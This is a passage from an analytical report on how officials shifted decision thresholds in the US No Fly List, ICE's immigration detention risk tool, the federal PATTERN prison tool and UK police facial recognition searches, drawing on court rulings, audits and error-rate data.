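The letters vary greatly in detail. By the time the Ninth Circuit ruled on the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr*, four plaintiffs remained. As Fisher recounts, the government told one that he had allegedly written posts in favour of bombing Jewish settlements and had emailed Anwar al-Aulaqi, a militant cleric. It accused two others of weapons training in Somalia. The fourth learned only that officials had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. He could explain why he went, but he couldn't tell which part of the trip worried them. The government gave the trial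 court a fuller explanation in secret.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in 2019. It held that the procedure had been adequate for these four men, or that any shortcomings had made no difference, but did not decide whether it would be adequate for others. All four had disputed the reasons and asked for more information, but none had submitted evidence. Their ACLU lawyers pointed out that none of the men had ever been charged with a crime, although each had been barred from flying for more than nine years.

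Few people have used the new procedure. In the almost two years that GAO studied, nine US persons asked why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of September 2023, officials had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of TSA and stayed on the list. The leaked figures put 800 US persons on the No Fly List in August 2013, so nine requests is very few unless the number of US persons on the list has since fallen sharply. Some people may not know about the procedure, and others may doubt that a partial summary of the evidence would help them.

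### Elhady and the people who can still fly

In the next big lawsuit, Elhady and 22 other American citizens tried to extend those rights to the wider watchlist. They said that they could fly but faced repeated searches and long detentions at the border. In April 2015, as Elhady was returning from a trip to Canada, officers handcuffed him and held him for more than ten hours, during which he needed emergency medical care. He had complained to DHS TRIP that January, but its final letter in May did not tell him whether he was on the list.

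The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the plaintiffs in 2019. It called DHS TRIP a "black box" because people who complained about the wider list weren't told whether they were on it or what the evidence was. When the government appealed, the court had not decided on a remedy but was considering whether to extend the new No Fly procedure to the whole watchlist.

In March 2021 the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision. Due process applies only when the government takes away life, liberty or property, and the judges concluded that delays and searches did not take away the plaintiffs' liberty to travel. Most of the airport delays lasted an hour or less, and the plaintiffs could drive or take a train. Two other appeals courts had already rejected similar claims. Since the plaintiffs had lost no protected liberty, the court didn't need to decide whether DHS TRIP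 was adequate, although it doubted that judges could order a better procedure.

The judges put little weight on Elhady's worst experiences because the plaintiffs were challenging the whole system, and precedent required the court to consider typical cases. That is a reasonable legal rule, but it can underestimate the harm of a low threshold. The cost rule uses the average harm of a false positive, which includes rare, severe cases as well as common, mild ones. If most listed travellers lose an hour and a few spend a night in handcuffs, those few nights may account for much of the total harm. The court said that people treated this way can sue over the particular search or arrest, but a successful claim would compensate that person without necessarily changing how officials decide whom to list.

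Secrecy also made some harms hard to prove. The plaintiffs argued that the list damaged their reputations and job prospects, since hundreds of private bodies can consult part of it. The judges replied that the government does not publish the list and that no plaintiff had identified an employer who used it against them. One man believed that the list had cost him a police job, but his only evidence was that friends who applied had got interviews. The court was right to call such evidence speculative, but stronger evidence is hard to get when the government won't confirm that a person is on the list and employers don't have to explain rejections.

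*Elhady Reversed*, a law review essay on the two rulings, attributes the outcome to courts' habit of deferring to the government on national security. The Fourth Circuit did defer on that subject, but it based its decision on the narrow definition of liberty, so more scepticism about secrecy would not have been enough for the plaintiffs to win.

### Getting off the list by suing

Some people leave the list while their lawsuits are still under way. The Screening Center has an informal policy for people who have both sued and filed a watchlist complaint with DHS TRIP. According to GAO, the center's redress office asks the relevant agencies to review the person's file and gives them ten days to send any information that might change the listing. The final decision can take longer, because the deadline applies only to the agencies' updates. People who file a complaint without suing have no comparable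 deadline.

These removals can also prevent a ruling. American courts may decide only ongoing disputes, so if the government removes a plaintiff from the No Fly List, it can argue that no dispute remains. The ACLU (2023) told the Supreme Court that the government had "systematically" ended lawsuits this way, with brief statements that the plaintiff was no longer listed.

The pattern doesn't prove bad faith. An agency that reviews a file under a deadline may honestly find that the suspicion has faded, and it would make no sense to keep someone off planes just so that a judge could rule on the case. But the government can also remove the people whose cases it expects to lose and defend the listings it is sure of, in which case judges would see mostly the stronger listings. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

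Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, brought the Supreme Court case. According to his complaint, FBI agents told him during a business trip to Sudan in 2009 that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he would inform on members of his mosque. He refused and travelled on to the United Arab Emirates, where, he said, the authorities detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He then lived in Sweden until 2015. The government removed him from the list in May 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss his lawsuit.

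In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Fikre. The government had said that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The justices found that this did not show the dispute was over, because the government might still relist him if he repeated whatever had led to the first listing. They also rejected the government's argument that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*.

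The ruling let Fikre's lawsuit continue, but it did not decide whether the government had been wrong to list him. The justices called their judgment provisional because the government might still show that it would not relist him. The ruling also made it harder for the government to end other lawsuits just by removing the plaintiff from the list.

A sufficiently firm promise from the government can apparently still end a case. In April 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case of Fahmi Moharam, an American and Yemeni citizen whom the government had removed from the No Fly List. Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025) reports that the court relied on the government's assurance that he would not return to the list.

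Four months later the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result for Saadiq Long, a truck driver who had served in the US Air Force for almost 11 years. He had first sued in 2015. In April 2019 TSA decided that he belonged on the No Fly List, citing his participation in "training" and an arrest in Turkey. The Screening Center later removed him while his case was before the appeals court, which ruled in 2022 that his challenge to that listing was moot. In August 2025, *Long v. Bondi* (Rushing and Gregory, 2025) revived the challenge because of the Fikre decision. The government had promised Long only that it would not relist him on "currently available information", much the same assurance that had failed to make Fikre's case moot.

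The court also revived Long's challenge to his place on the wider watchlist. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Elhady*, he could point to something specific he stood to lose. TSA had preliminarily refused him two credentials he wanted for his work, one for secure transport facilities and the other for hazardous cargo. The court accepted this as an injury a judge could remedy, so his challenge could continue, but it did not decide whether his claim was valid.

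Long had already won a change in local policing. Oklahoma City police stopped him five times between November 2022 and January 2023 because, he said, their database showed him as a known or suspected terrorist. In February 2023 the department agreed not to stop him or anyone else solely on that basis. The agreement did not change the watchlist, but it made being listed less harmful for people driving through the city.

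### Challenges to the standard itself

Courts have come closest to ruling on the standard when plaintiffs argued that it was too vague. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia repeated an earlier warning that "completely innocent conduct" could start a chain of speculation that ends with a listing. It also objected that officials may consider a person's travel, friends, finances and religion, although race, religion or protected speech can't be the only basis for a listing. The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision, so this criticism has no legal effect.

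Seven weeks after the Virginia ruling, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the No Fly List in *Kashem*. Judge Fisher wrote that the criteria were clear enough for people accused of training with militants or advocating terrorist violence, and that predictions of future crime are not automatically too vague. The court declined to decide whether the criteria were too vague in general, so people with much weaker evidence against them could still raise the argument. But the government seems most likely to remove those people from the list before a judge can rule.

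The procedure adopted after *Latif* has made it harder to challenge a No Fly listing in an ordinary trial court. The head of TSA now makes the final decision on complaints about the list, and under federal law, challenges to TSA's orders go straight to the appeals courts. The Ninth Circuit therefore refused to consider whether the evidence justified keeping the four men in *Kashem* on the list. Nine years after the lawsuit began, it ruled that they had brought that part of the case in the wrong court.

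The Fourth Circuit said in *Elhady* that any major change to the watchlist was a matter for "the democratic branches". In practice that mostly means the executive, since Congress does not vote on the watchlisting guidance. One of Long's remaining claims is that Congress never gave the executive adequate instructions for running the list. When the appeals court sent his case back in August 2025, ten years after he first sued, no judge had decided whether the government had enough evidence to list him.

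## How were the risk tools for immigration detention and prisons changed?

Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a points system, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), to help decide whether to hold arrested immigrants while their deportation cases are pending. Between 2014 and 2017, officials changed the points it assigned, its cut-points and the list of recommendations it could make, which by 2017 no longer included release.

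Congress requires ICE to detain some immigrants, including people with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain anyone else it arrests, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without bond. Regulations require officers to decide case by case whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond. The tool's recommendation matters most for people ICE is free to release.

### Points, classes and recommendations in 2013

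*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the tool's method from more than 1,700 pages of government documents. An officer first asks about illness, pregnancy, past torture and other "special vulnerabilities", and the system checks whether the law requires detention. It then calculates two scores, one for danger to the public and one for the risk of flight.

The public safety score came mostly from criminal records. The charge that brought someone to ICE's attention added 2 points if it was minor and up to 7 if it was among the most serious. Earlier convictions added more points, though old ones counted for less. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 points, the same as a kidnapping charge, even if the person wasn't convicted. A total of 0 to 4 points meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

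Ties to the community lowered an immigrant's flight-risk score. A woman who had a lawyer and had lived for a year with her husband, a US citizen, scored −5 if no other factors applied. That put her in the "low" class, which covered scores of −5 and below. Without the lawyer, she would have scored −4 and been classed as medium risk. Having no stable address added 2 points, and three or more earlier voluntary returns added 5. Anyone who scored 2 or more was classed as high risk.

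The two classes together determined whether the tool recommended releasing the person, detaining them but offering a bond, or detaining them without bond. For some combinations, the tool made no recommendation and printed "supervisor to determine". An ICE supervisor always made the final decision. Supervisors had to explain in writing why they overrode a recommendation, but they could detain or release someone without a written explanation if the tool had made no recommendation.

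The tool was strict from the start. Early in 2013, it recommended release for only 0.8% of all the people it assessed, some of whom the law required ICE to detain. Supervisors released 10%, but they also held 76% without bond, compared with the 47% the tool had recommended.

Evans and Koulish doubt that the points ever measured danger. When the tool was used to set the security level of a detainee's housing, it dropped the 7 points for drunk driving and scored the offence as a lesser one, as ICE's own list did. They take this as a sign that the designers knew 7 points was too many. The designers have a better defence than Evans and Koulish allow, because someone who drives drunk is a danger on the road but can't drive in detention. A more serious problem is that when Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of factors and points, they received nothing that showed where these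 came from.

### January 2014: fitting the tool to its users

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. Most often, a programming mismatch led the tool to suggest bond for people in fast-track deportation, and supervisors changed it to detention without bond. The next most common reason was a drunk driving charge. Whatever the tool recommended, some field offices detained everyone with such a charge, and others set a standard bond of $25,000.

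In January 2014, ICE changed the tool's scoring rather than telling field offices to follow the existing version. It told the offices to expect fewer overrides because the new version matched the decisions they were already making.

Two changes combined to raise the risk class of some people with drug convictions. Possession of drugs other than marijuana rose from 2 points to 4, and the top of the "low" public safety class fell from 4 points to 3. Either change alone would have left a person whose only offence was a recent conviction for such possession in the low class, because 4 points was low under the old cut-point and 2 points was low under the new one. Together, the changes made that person a medium risk and ruled out a recommendation for release. The new cut-point alone had the same effect on someone with two recent traffic offences, worth 4 points in all.

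Some of the changes were lenient. Petty theft fell from 4 points to 2, and ties such as a citizen spouse or child counted for more. The low flight-risk class now included scores up to −2, and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low public safety score and a medium flight risk. ICE wanted to release more people with community ties and no record, and to detain more people with a record.

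According to Evans and Koulish, the documents show that ICE based these changes on what supervisors had decided, not on what released people had done. A study of who absconded or committed crimes might have supported some of the same changes. If ICE judges a tool by how often officers agree with it, the easiest way to improve it by that measure is to make it copy the officers, but a tool that copies them can't show whether they detain too many people.

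### February 2015 and June 2017: fitting the tool to policy

In November 2014 the Obama administration announced new deportation priorities, which included people who had entered the country since the start of that year. The following February, ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to add 14 points for entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014. A total of 9 was enough for the "high" class. The score no longer counted most of the older evidence, including whether a person had absconded before. Someone who had fled a deportation order could therefore get a lower score than a newcomer who had never missed a hearing.

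The public safety points changed less. The score for minor traffic offences fell from 2 points to zero, while the score for suspected gang membership rose from 5 points to 9, which is enough on its own to put a person in the "high" class.

ICE also removed bond from the tool's possible recommendations. The three public safety classes and three flight-risk classes form nine combinations. The table shows how many of these combinations led to each recommendation for people with no deportation order, no recorded vulnerability and no charge that made detention mandatory.

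| Recommendation | 2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supervisor to determine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detain, with bond offered | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Detain without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Only a low score on both scales still led the tool to recommend release. In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed that option too. The tool could then recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor.

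ICE seems to have changed the points at the same time. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*, Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020) compared the scoring rules before and after the change. They are lawyers for detained immigrants, but their scoring table came from ICE. It appeared to give 14 points to everyone who had entered without inspection, whatever the date. A woman who crossed the border in 1997 would have gone from zero points to 14, although her conduct had not changed. An ICE email said that all the tool's recommendations would now be "compliant" with the new president's executive orders on immigration.

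Elections change how much harm officials will accept from each kind of error, and a government that wants to detain more people can lower a cut-point and defend that choice. Giving 14 points for a date of entry, however, changes the estimate and presents a policy preference as a prediction that someone will abscond. Evans and Koulish cite research that most newly arrived asylum seekers attend their hearings. The changes of 2015 and 2017 count as threshold drift because nothing in the documents suggests that new evidence about flight or crime prompted them.

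Removing "release" goes further than moving a cut-point, because the tool then cannot recommend release even for someone with the lowest score. This amounts to a threshold of zero, which makes sense under the cost rule only if detaining a harmless person does no harm.

### What happened to low-risk people in New York

The best outcome data cover ICE's New York field office, which is responsible for the city, Long Island and several counties to the north. The most quoted figures come from the lawsuit that challenged the office's practice. The complaint, published as The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020), used ICE's own records. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low risk, compared with 3% from June 2017 to September 2019.

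The change was more gradual than those two averages suggest. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) breaks similar records down by month and by version of the tool. Before February 2015, the office released between 50% and 70% of people who scored low on both scales. After the Obama administration's changes that month, the rate fell to between 30% and 40%. Under the versions introduced from June 2017, it was below 5%.

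Most of the increase in detention also came early among all the people the office was free to release, including those with higher scores. The office held 60% of them without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015, 94% in 2016 and 98% in 2018.

Some of the jump in 2015 probably reflects a change in whom ICE arrested, since the new enforcement priorities were meant to focus on people with serious records. Of the people held without bond in New York, the tool rated 17% a high danger to the public in 2013 and 58% in 2015. But ICE had lowered the cut-point for "high" from 12 points to 9 between those years, so some of the people rated high in 2015 would have been rated medium under the old rules. A change in arrests also can't easily explain why the office held 35% of low-risk people without bond in 2014 but about two-thirds after February 2015.

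The near disappearance of bond is the clearest sign that the tool influenced decisions. Supervisors offered bond in 21% of cases in 2013 and 14% in 2014. Once the tool stopped recommending it, they offered it to 45 people in 2015 and one in 2016, although the law still allowed them to set bond whenever they thought it right. Headquarters may have discouraged them in other ways, but the gradual decline in bond became steep only after the tool changed.

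### Did officers make the final decision?

When immigrants sued over the New York office's practice, ICE denied having a policy against release. It maintained that officers used their discretion in each decision, according to *Velesaca v. Decker*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. That is formally correct, since the tool has only ever made recommendations, and it fits part of the record on overrides.

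In February 2017, supervisors in New York overrode about 15% of the recommendations for people rated a low danger to the public. By May they overrode almost 40%, according to Koulish and Evans. The tool still recommended release for people with low scores on both scales, but officers increasingly detained them anyway. The new administration had told officers in February to grant release "sparingly", so the turn against release began with instructions to staff, before the software was changed in June.

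The override rate then dropped quickly because the tool no longer made the recommendations that officers had been rejecting, so the drop is not evidence that officers had come to trust it. Until June 2017, a supervisor who detained a person against a release recommendation had to explain why. After the change, supervisors instead had to explain releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, and nobody had to justify detaining a low-risk person.

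According to the complaint published by The Intercept, the New York office departed from recommendations to detain in fewer than 1% of cases. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should have departed from the stricter tool more often than before. The share of ICE arrests involving people without criminal convictions also rose from 13% in 2016 to 36% in 2019, which should have led to more releases.

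Immigration judges, who can review ICE's decisions weeks or months later, offered bond to about 40% of detained people who had a hearing. People with strong cases may be more likely to request a hearing, and by then they may have a lawyer and better evidence. Even so, it is hard to believe that officers who honestly assessed the same two risks, danger and flight, would find almost nobody fit for release.

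ICE therefore correctly says who signed the decisions but misdescribes how they were made. Evans and Koulish blame the algorithm for much of the harm, but in early 2017 the officers' decisions changed before the software did. Restoring the old software alone would not have brought back the old release rate while the instructions given to officers stayed the same.

### How the changes became public

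Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation a year earlier. The following month, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records under the Freedom of Information Act. It received almost nothing and sued in December. The data it eventually obtained became the basis of the 2020 lawsuit.

Evans, Koulish and their colleagues had been making requests for longer, starting in 2011, before the tool was in use nationally. When they asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the government replied that it had no such records. They sued, and the two sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office. The researchers then had to press the government to hand over what it had promised.

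ICE did not show the tool's scores to the people being assessed, their lawyers, or the immigration judges who reviewed their detention. Errors that a lawyer might have caught quickly could therefore last for years. Evans and Koulish found that the tool treated people charged with violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not made detention mandatory for that charge. They think the mistake may have affected thousands of people.

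### *Velesaca v. Decker* and the settlement of 2022

The class action was named after José Velesaca, whom ICE arrested in January 2020 and held in a county jail. He and the other plaintiffs argued that the New York office had a blanket policy of refusing release, and that this violated rules requiring a decision about each person. In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to stop any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017.

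The order's standard was weaker than it might seem, because ICE had removed bond from the tool two years before that date. In 2016, the office already detained 94% of the people it could have released. Low-risk people stood to gain the most, since a fair number of them were still being released until early 2017.

In a deposition that November, an ICE official testified that the office had not tried to find out which of its practices had become stricter. The office was still using the version of the tool that couldn't recommend release. Officers now recorded their reasons on a worksheet, but Belsher and colleagues reported that nobody was assigned to review the worksheets. The official said that no other practice had changed, because "we don't have a no release policy".

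The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, including vulnerabilities such as disability, and to consider what a person could afford when setting a bond. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) adds that officers had to be trained and record their reasons, and that ICE had to send the lawyers quarterly reports covering each arrest. The settlement applied only to people arrested by the New York office. It regulated how officers made decisions, and lawyers' descriptions of it mention no duty to restore the tool's release recommendation.

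Almost nothing changed in practice. Newsday gives the figures from a ruling by Hellerstein in 2025.

| Period | Released | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | about 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | less than 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) records the plaintiffs' claim that the office released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025. A change in the mix of people arrested could explain a difference of a few percentage points from earlier years, but it less easily explains a release rate this close to zero. Hellerstein found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way".

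Biden was president for most of those three years, so the practice can't be explained by one president's wishes. The tool stopped recommending bond under Obama and stopped recommending release under Trump, and the New York office kept detaining nearly everyone under Biden. By then, an officer who released someone was breaking with years of office practice as well as risking blame.

The quarterly reports were the most useful part of the settlement because they gave the plaintiffs' lawyers the numbers to prove that ICE was breaking it. The lawyers went back to court in March 2025, three years after the settlement, and Hellerstein ruled for them. ICE must draw up a compliance plan, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the legal organisations that brought the case. The monitoring was due to last three years, but it now lasts an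 extra day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

In July 2026 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing. The 2025 ruling concerned what officers did, and it is unclear from published accounts whether the tool can recommend release again. NYCLU still describes the tool as recommending detention for everyone unless an officer overrides it.

### PATTERN, a tool with published cut-points

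Federal prisons also sort people by risk, but under a law that specifies the method in much more detail. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Attorney General to develop a system that classifies prisoners as at minimum, low, medium or high risk of reoffending. The system is called the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). Its cut-points can determine when someone goes home, because prisoners in the minimum and low classes can use credits from approved programmes and activities to move earlier to home confinement or supervision.

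The Justice Department published PATTERN's points and cut-points in 2019, and the Act requires it to review and validate the tool every year. Evans and Koulish contrast this with the RCA, noting that the law on PATTERN also calls for transparency and public review of bias.

The cut-points remained open to political pressure. When the coronavirus reached the prisons in the spring of 2020, the Attorney General gave minimum-risk prisoners priority for home confinement. According to news reports that May, the Bureau of Prisons was moving to make the cut-point for "minimum risk" stricter, which would put some prisoners in that class into the next higher one. The timing was awkward because the government had just made the minimum-risk label far more valuable. A stricter cut-point can be justified if people in a class reoffend more often than its name implies, but officials who want to limit releases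 would make the same change.

Outsiders could debate the change to PATTERN's cut-points within weeks because they could compare the new ones with those from 2019. ICE had removed bond from the RCA's possible recommendations in 2015 without the public knowing, and its removal of release went unreported for a year. The Justice Department has since revised PATTERN again, under a law that requires it to publish and test the tool it uses. No comparable duty applied to ICE's changes, and Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had ever adjusted the RCA to reflect how many released people absconded or committed crimes.

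The legal basis for each tool also affected what a court could order. No statute required the RCA to predict accurately, so Velesaca's lawyers could not challenge it on that ground. They had to rely on each person's right to an individual decision, which ICE could claim to respect by having officers fill in a worksheet. A prisoner's lawyer, by contrast, can ask whether the Justice Department has carried out the review and validation that Congress ordered.

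Publicity and the statute do not explain the whole difference between the two tools. Congress passed the First Step Act partly to help prisoners leave earlier, while successive administrations wanted the RCA to support stricter immigration enforcement. Making figures public did little on its own for detained immigrants in New York. From 2022, ICE had to report its decisions to their lawyers every quarter, but it kept detaining almost everyone.

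## Why did British police restore a lower facial recognition threshold?

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software their forces use to search a national database of faces was biased. They raised its match threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change the following month because forces complained of too few leads. The forces used the software routinely and saw within weeks that it was returning fewer possible suspects. No publicised crime prompted the reversal, whereas the lower thresholds in child protection followed scandals.

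### How a search works

The Police National Database opened in 2011 because an inquiry after the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham had recommended a national system for sharing what local forces know. It holds about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained, according to *Summary* (2025), a report on tests of the search software by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Police run about 25,000 face searches on the database each month.

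An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, typically from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software scores each stored photograph for similarity to that picture. It then returns the highest-scoring ones, up to a set number, and leaves out any that score below the threshold. A false positive is a returned photograph of the wrong person, and a missed positive is a suspect whose photograph is in the database but not in the results. The score measures resemblance and is not a calibrated probability, so police can't apply the cost rule to it directly.

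A trained operator compares the returned photographs with the suspect's picture by eye. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer checks it and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. Official policy treats a match as intelligence, not evidence. If the operator and the officer both do this properly, the threshold affects only which photographs they look at, and police base arrests on other evidence.

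### One month at a higher threshold

In October 2023 the policing minister encouraged every chief constable to double the number of face searches on the database, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's letter*. That winter the Home Office commissioned tests of the software from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. By September 2024 the laboratory had found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

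Using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, or from about 14,000 to about 3,500 of every 25,000 monthly searches. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council withdrew its order.

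The forces had recent reasons to value the software. The UK government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) credits face searches with identifying 127 suspects in the riots of August 2024, weeks before the threshold rose. Pressure to search more continued after the reversal. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and search the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

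### The laboratory's error rates

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for five thresholds. The testers used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 police photographs. In 3,513 searches, the collection included a photograph of the volunteer, so the testers could measure how often the software found the right person. In another 3,914, it did not, so any result was wrong. Every row of the table except the last shows how often this second kind of search returned at least one wrong person.

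| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| All women | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| All men | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
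| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| *Right person found, when present* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman. At 0.70, it was only about five times as likely, but 72% of searches for Black women returned a wrong person, compared with 10% at 0.80. Comparing groups by ratio can therefore make a lower threshold look fairer even though it exposes more people in every group to suspicion.

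The people at risk of a false match are those in the database who resemble a suspect, and most of them belong to the suspect's demographic group. The laboratory estimated who they would be at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that suspects had the same demographic mix as people arrested. Black women would make up about 1% of suspects but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results, while white men would make up 69% of suspects and 29% of those wrong people.

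The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but it is probably 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software finds a suspect who is in the database in over 99% of searches, and in the laboratory it reached 99% only at 0.80 and below. The Home Office also says that the software is more likely to return wrong people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". That description is generous if the threshold is 0.80, because error rates at that setting differed significantly by sex, ethnicity and age.

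### How many of the lost matches were correct?

Police forces complained that the higher threshold gave them fewer possible matches. It removed roughly 10,500 a month, and no published figure shows how many of those were correct.

A hypothetical calculation suggests that the lower threshold could find few additional suspects. It assumes that the council raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, that the software finds suspects as reliably as it did in the laboratory, and that nearly all results at 0.90 are correct. The 3,500 results at the higher threshold would then come from about 3,800 searches in which the suspect was in the database. The lower threshold would find about 270 more of those suspects, and the other 10,200 or so extra results would contain only the wrong people. That error rate is much higher than the laboratory found at 0.80, but the police database is about 100 times larger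 than the test collection, so each search is more likely to return a lookalike.

This estimate could be wrong for real crime images, because the laboratory's pictures were generally sharp and well posed, while a security camera may record a blurred face from an awkward angle. A poor picture can lower the score of a correct match, so a high threshold could discard many real suspects. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The forces may have lost anywhere from a few hundred to thousands of good leads a month.

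The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or intelligence lead, which suggests that most searches achieve little at any threshold. If searches elsewhere are similar, investigators discard most of the possible matches the software returns. But this doesn't show whether the few useful ones would still be returned at a higher threshold.

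The council could have checked whether the lost matches were correct by asking operators to run a few hundred searches at both settings and record which extra results led to the right person. U.S. Bank's staff did something similar when they investigated a sample of transactions just below their cut-off. Without such a check, the reversal fits the definition of threshold drift. The council had raised the threshold because of new evidence about errors, but lowered it because the number of matches fell, which would have happened whether the lost matches were right or wrong.

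### Does the human check work?

The lower threshold has a better defence than the number of leads, which is that a false positive does little harm if operators and investigators reject the wrong matches. It takes a few minutes of staff time and does not harm the person in the photograph. Failing to identify a violent offender is far worse. In the invented calculation, the extra results are worth having if a missed suspect is at least 38 times as bad as a wasted review, which is easy to accept.

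In one example from the government's factsheet, a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran a facial recognition search and arrested him within 48 hours, and he was later jailed for life. Such cases show that searches can be valuable, but not that they would have failed at the higher threshold.

Critics doubt that extra staff time is the only drawback of the lower threshold. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database. But nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a wrong match.

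In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, where he had never been. According to Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, software used across the country had wrongly matched him to another man of south Asian heritage, and police held him for almost ten hours. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. The human checks did not prevent his arrest, though a single case can't show how often this happens, and his photograph might have scored above the higher threshold too.

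The police inspectorate examined those checks and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know" that matches were intelligence and not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Operators also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

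These findings don't establish how often the checks fail, and most investigators may do them properly. But the case for the lower threshold depends on these checks, and the Home Office announced the inspection only when it disclosed the bias, more than a year after the reversal. Checking is also difficult because the software selects the faces that look most like the suspect's from among 19 million.

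### Disclosure, audits and a promised law

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, and Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the following week. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only days before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

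The Home Office's main remedy is a new algorithm from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between demographic groups. The Home Office originally planned to test it in operation early in 2026. In November, the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start adopting it in 2027. The existing software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

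A better algorithm eases the trade-off, but the police still control the threshold. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide published alongside the factsheet, says that the police must decide the right balance of errors, taking into account their duty to treat people equally. The summary on the Idemia algorithm also leaves later changes to the national settings to the police, as "operational policy". If forces again complain of too few leads, the police could choose a setting at which the differences between groups return.

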